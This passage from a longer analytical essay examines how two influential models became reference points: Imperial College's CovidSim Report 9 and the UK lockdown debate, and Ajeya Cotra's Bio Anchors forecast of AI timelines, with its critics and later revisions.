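Imperial was one of several groups advising the government. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave ministers scientific advice, and the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling (SPI-M), whose members included teams from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), Warwick and Edinburgh, supplied SAGE with modelling. On 3 March SAGE considered separate mitigation studies by Imperial and LSHTM, which Ferguson recalls reaching similar results. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, a review that also gathered the opinions of government advisers, identifies two papers with scenarios of this kind that SAGE saw before the lockdown. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* introduces a later journal issue that collected twenty articles of evidence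 behind the advice from the first half of 2020.

The government was also changing course before the public saw Report 9. At SAGE on 13 March, Ferguson asked National Health Service (NHS) representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no. The next day he sent Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, slides comparing the two strategies, which he believes senior ministers saw on 15 March. The report came out on 16 March, by which time he thinks the government had in effect decided. Ferguson also credits the first hospital data, which suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had thought. He has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility for the lockdown, but the order of events supports him. It suggests that the Imperial work influenced ministers together with NHS evidence, and mostly before publication.

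The report probably became the public reference because people could read it. According to *Domesticating models*, British newspapers moved in early March from asking whether the disease would take hold to asking when. By mid-March the government was under growing pressure to publish its modelling, and the Imperial team wrote the report in four days, partly in response. It was short, gave death totals for both Britain and the United States (2.2 million American deaths with no action), and ended with a recommendation. Ferguson told the New Statesman that a French colleague had shown his results to President Macron, apparently as one of three pieces of evidence behind France's lockdown.

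By June 2020, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) had called CovidSim the leading British model and described Report 9 as "generally regarded" as the science behind the lockdown. People even gave the Imperial model's name to other models. When a group at Uppsala University simulated the epidemic in Sweden with its own program, Ferguson had to explain that this was not "the Imperial model" and shared none of its code.

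The prominence of a few groups may also have slowed the correction of an important estimate, the doubling time of cases. According to *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimates from the most established modelling groups and the leading journals dominated the discussion, and SAGE's consensus was a doubling time of five to six days. On 20 March the paper's researchers showed SPI-M evidence from Britain and other European countries that cases were doubling about every three days. An analysis by Public Health England, a government agency, was consistent with this. Over three weeks, cases grow 18-fold if they double every five days and 128-fold if they double every three.

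The Imperial and LSHTM teams had based their estimates largely on data from Wuhan. *Epidemic interventions* says that the Imperial model used a doubling time of five days and an R₀ of 2.2, while researchers at Manchester argued for a doubling time of about three days. Ferguson has said that his team assumed about 4.3 days and that the true figure at the fastest point was 3.3. Either way, the established estimates of the doubling time were too long. New data settled this objection to a parameter within days, but the epidemic was doubling twice a week at the time.

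### The quality of the code

Ferguson's team released the model's code in April 2020, after engineers from Microsoft and GitHub had helped to reorganise what he described as a "relatively monolithic" program. That spring, programmers who read it complained that it was hard to follow, poorly documented, and could give different answers when run twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The modellers replied that epidemics involve chance and that they averaged the results of many runs. This was true but did not fully answer the complaint, because a seed is meant to let someone else repeat a run exactly.

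Independent researchers reran the model and reproduced the published numbers. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files for the main British tables in *CovidSim Report 9*, and CODECHECK, a scheme in which researchers rerun each other's programs, issued a certificate for them. Rice and colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, averaged ten runs of each scenario and got essentially the same tables. Total deaths varied by about 5 per cent between runs, and the date of the peak by about five days.

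Both checks used the rewritten program, because the team had not released the one behind the original report. Neither check could show that the program was free of mistakes, since a faulty program can give the same wrong result every time. Models with different code provided better evidence. The Imperial team later repeated its British calculations with a simpler compartmental model and got almost identical results, and LSHTM's compartmental model gave similar ones. A bug in CovidSim could not explain this agreement. Critics were right that the code fell short of professional standards, but there is no sign that this changed the report's conclusions.

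### A higher R₀ and the school closures

The only inputs that Ferguson and colleagues tested in any depth were R₀, at values from 2.0 to 2.6, and the thresholds for starting and stopping each policy. Ferguson has said that CovidSim was too slow for a fuller sensitivity analysis in the time they had, and that he would otherwise have tested more values for the effects of distancing and quarantine. He did not think it essential to vary the death rate or the share of people who needed hospital, since the results simply scale with them. If only a third as many people had needed critical care, demand under the best mitigation policy would still have been nearly three times the number of available beds.

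Rice and colleagues reran CovidSim with an R₀ between 3 and 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic, and it tracked British deaths well through the first wave. They concluded that the model was sound and that the parameters available in March were at fault. This is good evidence that the model's structure could reproduce the real epidemic, but it does not show that the model could have forecast it, because they chose the values after seeing the deaths. They also acknowledged that changes to other parameters might have matched the data. A model with the wrong structure can also fit past data if one parameter absorbs the error, as in O'Hagan's example of a machine modelled without friction.

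Their other finding attracted more attention. In the report's mitigation scenarios, isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing the over-70s reduced deaths by about 49 per cent. Adding school closures lowered that reduction to about 30 per cent, which would mean roughly 100,000 more deaths, even though it also reduced the peak demand for beds a little further. The numbers were in the original report, but few people had noticed them.

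Closing schools keeps younger people from catching the disease during the three months of measures. When the measures end, many more people are still susceptible, so a second wave begins and reaches older people after they have stopped distancing. Without school closures, the epidemic passes mainly through younger people while older people are still protecting themselves. Rice and colleagues concluded that the measures best at suppressing the first wave could lead to more deaths in the long run, and that no mitigation strategy without a vaccine kept deaths below 200,000.

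Their rerun shows what the model implied, but it is weak evidence against the lockdown, because the scenarios assume that the measures end after a fixed period and that no vaccine arrives. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, and people who had avoided infection until then could gain immunity without catching the disease. Ferguson had already warned SAGE, in a paper of 25 February, that "too effective" measures would only delay transmission. This warning helped persuade advisers to concentrate on mitigation until mid-March.

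Wouter Edeling and colleagues carried out a much wider sensitivity analysis in 2021, in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. They found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of CovidSim's 940 parameters, and that the program magnified uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300 per cent. Uncertainty of that size would matter little for the choice between doing nothing and acting, because those outcomes differ by hundreds of thousands of deaths. It matters more for the suppression scenarios, where the published death totals run from 8,700 to 98,000 and depend on how strongly people respond to each policy. Even with the uncertainty included, the simulated deaths matched the real ones poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the model's structure and scenarios needed examination as well as its parameters.

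### What the model left out

A day after Report 9 appeared, Chen Shen, Nassim Taleb and Yaneer Bar-Yam published a short review with a structural objection, that the report had not simulated tracing and isolating the contacts of infected people. They argued that a strict lockdown could reduce cases to so few that tracing would control the rest, so the disease need not return when restrictions ended. The report had mentioned tracing as something to try once cases were low, following South Korea's example, but none of its scenarios included it. One reason was the state of British testing. SAGE had concluded in February that tracing would no longer be useful once the disease was spreading widely. The Imperial team added tracing by smartphone app to CovidSim in March and April, so the model's structure could accommodate tracing, but the report had no scenario in which the government had built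 the capacity for it.

Shen and his co-authors also criticized the model's treatment of super-spreading, in which a few people cause most infections. The model handled this better than its critics suggested, because its simulated people varied widely in infectiousness. However, the variation was random, and none of the policies targeted clusters of cases. People can also differ in how likely they are to catch a disease. If some are much more susceptible than others, they tend to become immune first, and the epidemic ends after infecting fewer people than it otherwise would. CovidSim's ages, households and workplaces represent part of this variation, but how much they missed was disputed throughout 2020.

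Changes in behaviour were harder to add to the model. The report said it was "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour without government orders, but its scenarios assumed they would not. Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley did model this, in a paper that SPI-M discussed on 11 March. In his model, frightened people cut their contacts once hospitals were overwhelmed, which partly suppressed the epidemic and stretched it to as long as 18 months, with between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Riley used this to argue for suppression. Ferguson thought history did not support such a long epidemic, and he has since pointed to Bulgaria. It largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020, and 0.25 per cent of its population died in two months.

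Ferguson's general reply is that nobody had a tested model of how people respond to an epidemic. That is a fair reason to leave something out of a forecast, but it meant the report's scenarios omitted the response that was most certain to happen. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), a transcript of evidence from June, shows how large the response could be. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist of Sweden, told MPs that contacts there fell by about 70 per cent after the government simply asked people to reduce them. Matt Keeling of Warwick recalled an early assumption that people would tolerate a lockdown for only four to five weeks, which he said had turned out to be "blatantly not true".

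The most visible failure involved care homes. On 25 March Ferguson told the same committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. By 10 June the official toll was above 40,000, and MPs asked him what had gone wrong. He said that travellers from Italy and Spain had brought in many more infections than the data showed, so the epidemic was further along than anyone knew. He also said that about half of the deaths were connected with care homes, where infection rates were perhaps four times those in the general population. This second error was structural, because none of the SPI-M models in use up to 23 March simulated care homes separately. The Imperial team had assumed, in line with government policy, that the most vulnerable people would be shielded, but staff who worked in several homes carried the infection from one to another. The team added care homes to both CovidSim and SirCovid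 in May.

Nobody extended CovidSim to estimate the harms of the policies themselves. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh and a member of SPI-M, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that advisers had been "looking at only one side of the equation". They had detailed projections of Covid-19 deaths, but he had seen no comparable analysis of lost schooling, delayed medical treatment, poorer mental health or economic damage. He supported the March lockdown but saw it as a panic measure that governments should replace quickly.

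Ferguson and colleagues recommended suppression even though they had said plainly that they were not considering the economic or ethical implications. Ferguson defends this as a practical judgement, arguing that suppression was the only option for a country that wanted a working health service. His reasoning holds if overwhelmed hospitals must be avoided whatever the consequences. The government had apparently accepted that premise by 15 March, but CovidSim could not provide it. His team later built another model, Daedalus, which divides the economy into 63 sectors and is designed to find the policies that preserve the most output within the limits of hospital capacity. It covers part of what Woolhouse wanted, but not education or mental health.

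### How SPI-M combined its models

SPI-M relied on more than one model. According to Ferguson, the committee put each question to at least two academic groups, and nearly always to three or more. The groups worked separately, often overnight, and then compared answers. He told MPs that this served as fast peer review, because agreement gave some confidence in the results and disagreement revealed uncertain data or possible mistakes.

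For R and for projections of up to about four weeks, SPI-M statistically pooled estimates from 8 to 12 models. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* describes this work for England. The method resembles how medical researchers combine the results of several trials, and it gives a wider range when the groups disagree. Forecasting hubs in other countries also pooled models this way. For longer scenarios, such as the effects of a lockdown, SPI-M compared the models' results and wrote a consensus statement in words.

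This reduced the dependence on CovidSim. If its simulated households and workplaces had distorted the projections of mitigation, LSHTM's compartmental model would probably have given a different answer. But the groups used much of the same evidence from Wuhan, so a second model did not independently check the doubling time. Nicholas Davies of LSHTM told MPs that his group had built its Covid-19 model almost from scratch and had still ended up with a structure very similar to Ferguson's. Comparing the models could not reveal errors they all shared, such as leaving out care homes, and almost none of them tried to predict how people would change their behaviour.

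SPI-M's consensus could also delay a dissenting estimate. When the Imperial team estimated in February that close to 1 per cent of infected people would die, some members doubted that they should depend on a single group. In its consensus statement of 17 February, SPI-M called the fatality rate difficult to estimate and did not quote Imperial's figure. It gave a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent in March, after LSHTM had produced its own estimate from an outbreak on a cruise ship. Caution was reasonable given how little evidence there was, but Ferguson regrets the delay, and later studies of Britain's first wave mostly found rates of about 0.9 to 1.6 per cent.

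The consensus on R caused a different problem because the public came to treat it as a measure of danger. R does not measure how many people are infected or who they are, and the official figure described transmission two to three weeks earlier. Woolhouse said that the committee had perhaps "created a monster". He explained that at one point R was below 1 in the general population and above 1 in care homes, which was worse than the reverse.

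### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its Module 2 report, on how the government had made its decisions. The *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier, and that modelling shows this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a 48 per cent reduction in first-wave deaths. It also says that a mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had brought in restrictions sooner.

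The figure came from a study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial, not from CovidSim. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates the study to 2021. The team used SirCovid, a model that divides each region's population by age and stage of infection. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, blood tests and other data, and let the rate of contact change over time so that the simulated epidemic followed the real one. Researchers can then use the model to estimate what would have happened if contacts had fallen earlier.

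If infections double every 3.3 days, they increase about 4.4-fold in a week, so stopping that growth a week earlier would prevent roughly 77 per cent of the deaths. A reduction of 48 per cent corresponds to infections slightly less than doubling in the week. This would fit an epidemic that was already slowing, since the government had advised people on 16 March to isolate when ill and avoid social contact. Ferguson had similarly told MPs in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have reduced the death toll by at least half.

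Critics objected to both the certainty and the size of the claim. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported an analysis by Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford, who accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) called the idea that one extra week could have nearly halved deaths "simply not credible". It cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that found lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and another study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that had acted earlier.

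The 3 per cent and 48 per cent figures may be less contradictory than they look. If people reduce their contacts mostly voluntarily, as Giesecke said they had in Sweden, the legal order adds little, but when contacts fall still matters a great deal. SirCovid cannot separate the two causes because it represents both the law and people's own caution as changes in the same contact rate. The study of timing is a more serious challenge to the Inquiry, although countries that acted early also differed from those that acted late in other ways that affect deaths.

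The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, looked into the complaint. Its director general wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Humpherson questioned the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the number of deaths. He also raised a problem with the counterfactual, the imagined course of events with which the model compares the real one. He confirmed with Ferguson that the estimate took account of the voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown, which the original study had not made clear, and warned that the summary could mislead readers about what the 23,000 referred to. A reader who saw only the summary would have credited the whole effect to the mandatory order.

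In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the 800-page main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and promised stricter checks on the statistics in future summaries. But he did not withdraw the finding that the lockdown came a week too late, which he said was based on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard. That evidence extends beyond Imperial. Keeling and Davies both told MPs in 2020 that locking down earlier would have been better, and Davies cited his own group's modelling. The figure of 23,000, however, comes from SirCovid alone.

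## 2020 to 2026: the Bio Anchors report on AI timelines

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a forecast on the forum LessWrong that AI would transform the world around 2050. Events tested the epidemic models of 2020 within months, but this forecast will take decades to test. Until then, people can judge it only by its inputs and reasoning. Cotra worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the foundation had about $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety.

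Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) became known as Bio Anchors because it used the computation done by brains and by evolution to estimate how much computation an advanced AI would need. Cotra asked readers not to spread its key graphs on social media, since the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Within two years, the report was the reference model for AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

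### From brains to computation

Cotra asked when a project could first afford to train a "transformative model", one that, once people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken roughly 10²³ FLOP to train.

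Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would need. Cotra started from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. The research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes several possible answers in its summary, *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), including the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 and all the computation nervous systems have done since neurons evolved. To estimate the evolutionary total, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the processing power of a nematode worm.

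The other four anchors describe an artificial neural network with a brain's processing power, and estimate its training as

FLOP needed = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience

Cotra assumed that the technology of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. A second of experience is the data a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words for someone reading. The amount of experience a network needs depends on how many connections it has, since larger networks need more examples, and on how long each example lasts, which she called the effective horizon. A system that predicts the next word can learn from examples about a second long, while for one that manages projects it may take months to see whether a change in its behaviour helped.

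The table gives Cotra's weight for each anchor, her median estimate of the training compute needed with 2020 algorithms, and how far and how fast she expected better algorithms to reduce that requirement.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight (%) | Median FLOP needed | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain up to age 32 | 5 | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
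| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 15 | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | As many connections as the human genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 10 | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 20 | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
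| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems | 10 | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

### From computation to a date

Cotra then estimated how much computing power projects could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Under her assumptions, effective compute (the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

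The time needed to reach a given requirement is then

years = log₁₀(requirement ÷ starting compute) ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap to be closed at about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.4 orders of magnitude, so closing the gap takes 30 years, from 2020 to 2050. This calculation leaves out Cotra's faster growth before 2025 and her limits on each trend, but it comes close to her answer. Her full model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

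### How it became the starting point

Some people who disagreed with Cotra's date still used her model as their reference point. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, thought her estimates of the computation needed were much too high. Yet when people asked for his views on timelines, he first asked whether they had read her report. He told those who had which of her numbers he would change, and told the others why "all discussion of AI timelines should begin there". He compared the framework to climate models and thought everyone's timelines should be variations on it. Someone who believed that data was the bottleneck, for example, could enter a higher computation requirement that fell only as fast as people could gather data.

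In a review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI gave Bio Anchors half of the total weight among five model-based forecasts, nearly twice as much as the next. It also gave Cotra's personal forecast 17 per cent of the weight among judgement-based forecasts, so her work counted in both groups. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's values for the model's inputs with forecasts from a large tournament, though the tournament did not cover the FLOP requirement.

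In October 2022, a survey asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The 91 respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else, including Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. Anyone could answer, so the sample may not represent either forum. The survey may also understate the deference to Cotra, because people like to think their views are their own. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an "inside view" that was partly picked up from the people around them.

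The post that launched the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), raised the concern that everyone's knowledge of timelines might come from the same ten or so people. In one of its examples of clear reporting, the speaker had put their own numbers into the Bio Anchors framework after 30 minutes' thought and got a median of 2030, but did not know whether they accepted the framework's assumptions. Such a person would look like an independent forecaster, even though all their equations came from Cotra.

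By then, a change in Cotra's opinion was news. When she moved her median estimate to 2040, Stein-Perlman (2022) announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add the word "median" to the title so that people wouldn't think they were safe until 2040.

### Did the report steer Open Philanthropy?

Yudkowsky thought the report had done harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, December 2025), he accused Open Philanthropy and its allies of letting bad estimates control their funding and of promoting those estimates over better ones. His main example was Cotra's median of 30 years. He also recalled the foundation's staff telling him that views like hers would decide whether his institute received money. He invited insiders to prove him wrong.

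A researcher whose academic centre had received money from the foundation agreed that around 2020 the foundation's typical view was a median AI timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. He said this had little effect on grants for technical research, because grant-makers mostly prepare for early arrival whatever date they think most likely. He recalled that someone at the foundation had refused to give him their opinion on a question because they did not want grantees to adapt their beliefs to the funder's. He accepted that some communities had deferred heavily to the foundation, but thought they did so more because of its reputation for careful thinking than because of its money.

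Another commenter said that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than the official-looking numbers implied. He quoted a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and said this belief was an important reason for giving the risk such high priority. Yudkowsky was unmoved and compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who concedes a 10 per cent chance that it will go down within the week.

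These are mostly people's memories of organisations they liked or disliked, and the 2016 statement is the only dated evidence. It suggests that the foundation's priorities depended on the chance of AI arriving early. Cotra's model put that chance at 15 per cent by 2036, which supported the foundation's existing policy. Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to answer, because most people who heard about Bio Anchors probably heard "2050", and the foundation had paid for the work that produced that number.

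### Objections to the method and to the numbers

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He later summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He thought the computation done by brains or worms was not useful evidence about an engineered system that would work differently. He also expected new methods that a smooth trend in algorithmic progress could not represent. He argued that if current methods needed until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. He added a joke known as Platt's Law, that forecasts of advanced AI always put it about 30 years away. No choice of FLOP requirement or halving time would have met either of his main objections, because both were about the structure of the model.

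Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report did not make. He saw the model as a tool for informing timelines, more useful for setting bounds on them than for predicting a specific year. He argued that if brute-force training could work by a certain date, people would probably have found a more efficient approach by then. On his blog, Cold Takes, he agreed that Bio Anchors "acts as if" developers would build AI in one particular way, and that they almost certainly wouldn't.

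Cotra had also described her question as narrower than when transformative AI would arrive. But the report gave a median, which a bound doesn't need. Cotra had even argued that the model overstated the chance of early arrival, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and understated the chance of arrival over the longer term.

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the model mostly restated an assumption about Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation. If the price keeps falling for long enough, the world eventually reaches almost any anchor, however strange, as in the earlier steady-doubling example. Alexander replied that every forecast depends on background assumptions, and that the model was useful because it calculated a date from this one. More broadly, nostalgebraist argued that a long and complicated report could depend on one or two weakly supported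 numbers. He mentioned algorithmic progress in passing as another example.

Other critics kept the framework but changed parts of it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months re-examining one anchor for *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* kept the trends in algorithms, investment and the price of computation, but replaced the biological estimates of the FLOP needed with a different calculation.

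In an April 2020 review, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected to the "ecumenical" way the draft combined its anchors. A weighted average keeps some probability at every anchor, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, which makes sense if the anchors are rival theories, of which at most one can be right. If they are instead rough measurements of one unknown number, combining them should give a much narrower range near the most precise ones.

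### Cotra's revision and Davidson's extension

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. Her main reason was that she now thought AI could have a transformative effect by automating only most AI research, because the faster progress would soon produce systems that could do everything else. This lowered her estimate of the computation required and made it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough. She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. That correction equals about two and a half years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

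She wrote that her forecasts for algorithms, hardware and spending had been simple trendlines she "didn't put very much thought into", and suggested replacing them with a model in which progress depends on investment. She gave no new estimate for algorithmic progress. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it was doubling every year.

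Cotra acknowledged pressures in both directions. She suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly, because a bigger change would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. The first pressure probably affects anyone who has published a reference number, including the panels that kept the climate sensitivity range.

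Commenters also noticed that an advance in AI could push the model's date later. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller networks on more data. But Bio Anchors fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so more data per connection meant more computation and a later date. One reader thought this showed how little weight the biological comparison deserved.

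Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the model in which progress depends on investment. Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, kept the core of Bio Anchors and made two changes. In the new model, spending on AI accelerates as its economic value becomes clear, and AI systems increasingly automate work, including research on hardware and algorithms, before they can do everything. The speed of the final stage depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate the first 20 per cent, and Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. In the research half of the model, which uses a standard idea from growth economics, doubling the effort put into software research doubles software performance 1.25 times.

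This gave a median of 2043. Davidson's revision changed the model's structure in a way that critics of the original could welcome, and it came from the foundation that had sponsored Bio Anchors. It still assumed that human-level AI would require about 10³⁶ FLOP in total, close to the middle of Cotra's range.

### The rate that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with what Epoch AI had since measured. Alexander used this comparison in February 2026 to work out why Cotra's date looked about 20 years too late. He thought most of her premises had held up well, including that AI would improve mainly through more computing power and along fairly smooth trends. She had also come close on spending and the price of computation. But he found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold, and attributed most of the gap to algorithms.

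The 3.6 figure is doubtful because Alexander's post also gives it as the measured growth in physical computing power alone. Crox's own post, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), puts the expected growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold and the measured growth at about 12-fold. The expected growth matches the rate implied by Cotra's assumptions after 2025. The table applies the formula above to twelve orders of magnitude.

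| Growth in effective compute per year | Source of the rate | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions after 2025, and Davidson's original settings | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for the expected rate | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements, as Alexander reports them | 12 | 2032 |

The growth rate matters so much because it applies to the entire distance. If growth were 2.5-fold a year, Cotra would have had to put human-level AI fewer than five orders of magnitude away, instead of twelve, to get the same 2032 date.

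Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress depended mainly on one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a task nobody can do yet. She warned readers, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Epoch AI later estimated progress at about threefold a year, which halves the requirement roughly every eight months. Alexander explains the difference by saying that AlexNet's task was easy and researchers had already found most of the easy savings, while the hardest tasks still had plenty left.

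Algorithms were probably only part of the problem. In Davidson's settings, physical computing power grew about 1.9-fold a year, against the four- to fivefold that Crox took from Epoch AI. Algorithms improved about 1.3-fold a year, against threefold, a shortfall of about the same size. Neither Cotra nor Davidson had allowed for companies running their training for longer, which adds to physical computing power. Correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress alone would not have been enough, because she also limited the total. At threefold a year, the 100-fold improvement she allowed for the short-horizon anchor would have run out in just over four years.

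Crox reran Davidson's model with the new growth rates, and its date for the full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure, by estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks and working forwards from there. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth as training becomes more expensive, his average was 2030.

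Alexander reported this as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but growth rates accounted for only about half of the shift. The other half came from a new estimate of how far away full automation was, based on what existing AI could do. Crox said it was hard to give this estimate a firm empirical basis.

### A wrong number or a wrong method

Alexander concluded that one badly estimated parameter could ruin an otherwise good model. Critics on LessWrong replied that the method itself had failed. They agreed that multiplying rough guesses often works, because the errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of two, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this only helps if every input has some connection to the answer. They saw the nematodes as a sign that some of Cotra's inputs had none, and thought that averaging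 these with better ones had hidden the problem.

Alexander had already answered part of this. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The nematodes therefore have little effect on the median, but so does most of the biology in the report. In a later post, *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a more damaging point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had based the 300-fold gap between the brain and the technology of 2020 on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given nearly the same gap in 2000 or 2040, so they were weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020. Alexander, who had apparently not come across this point in five years of argument over the anchors, asked whether everyone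 had missed it.

The critics also pointed to reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computation after training. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 without the hundredfold increase in training computation that had separated earlier generations. Bio Anchors counted only training computation, so the critics regarded reasoning models as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considered their effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The disagreement is partly about how to classify new methods, since an analyst can count almost any of them as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Doing so keeps the framework intact but makes it hard for any discovery to count as evidence against it.

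Each reading explains part of what happened. Much of the error in the date came from using the wrong growth rate, and the actual rate has been measured. The criticism of the method explains why later models kept the Bio Anchors projection of growth in effective compute but dropped the biological anchors. Kokotajlo replaced the anchors with his own estimates, Epoch AI calculated the requirement another way, and Crox worked forwards from current systems. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the anchors, but his doubts about extrapolating effective compute look weaker, because that extrapolation has worked reasonably well so far.

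Yudkowsky was also right about the direction of the error, although he offered no model that anyone could check. One commenter in the 2025 dispute pointed out that he had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter calculated that Cotra's forecast will prove closer than his if AI able to do this arrives after 2037. Alexander's judgement that 2050 was too late also relied on other people's current forecasts, since the real date was not yet known. Many of those forecasts also extrapolate effective compute, so they are not a fully independent test.

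Cotra might have done better with ranges for prices and algorithmic progress. She gave the FLOP requirement a very wide distribution, but used single trendlines for these two inputs. Two years later, with more data, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this made the model overconfident. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. Cotra let readers enter their own values, and she tested which inputs mattered. But she thought the length of the effective horizon was the largest uncertainty, so she gave much less attention to the rate of algorithmic progress.

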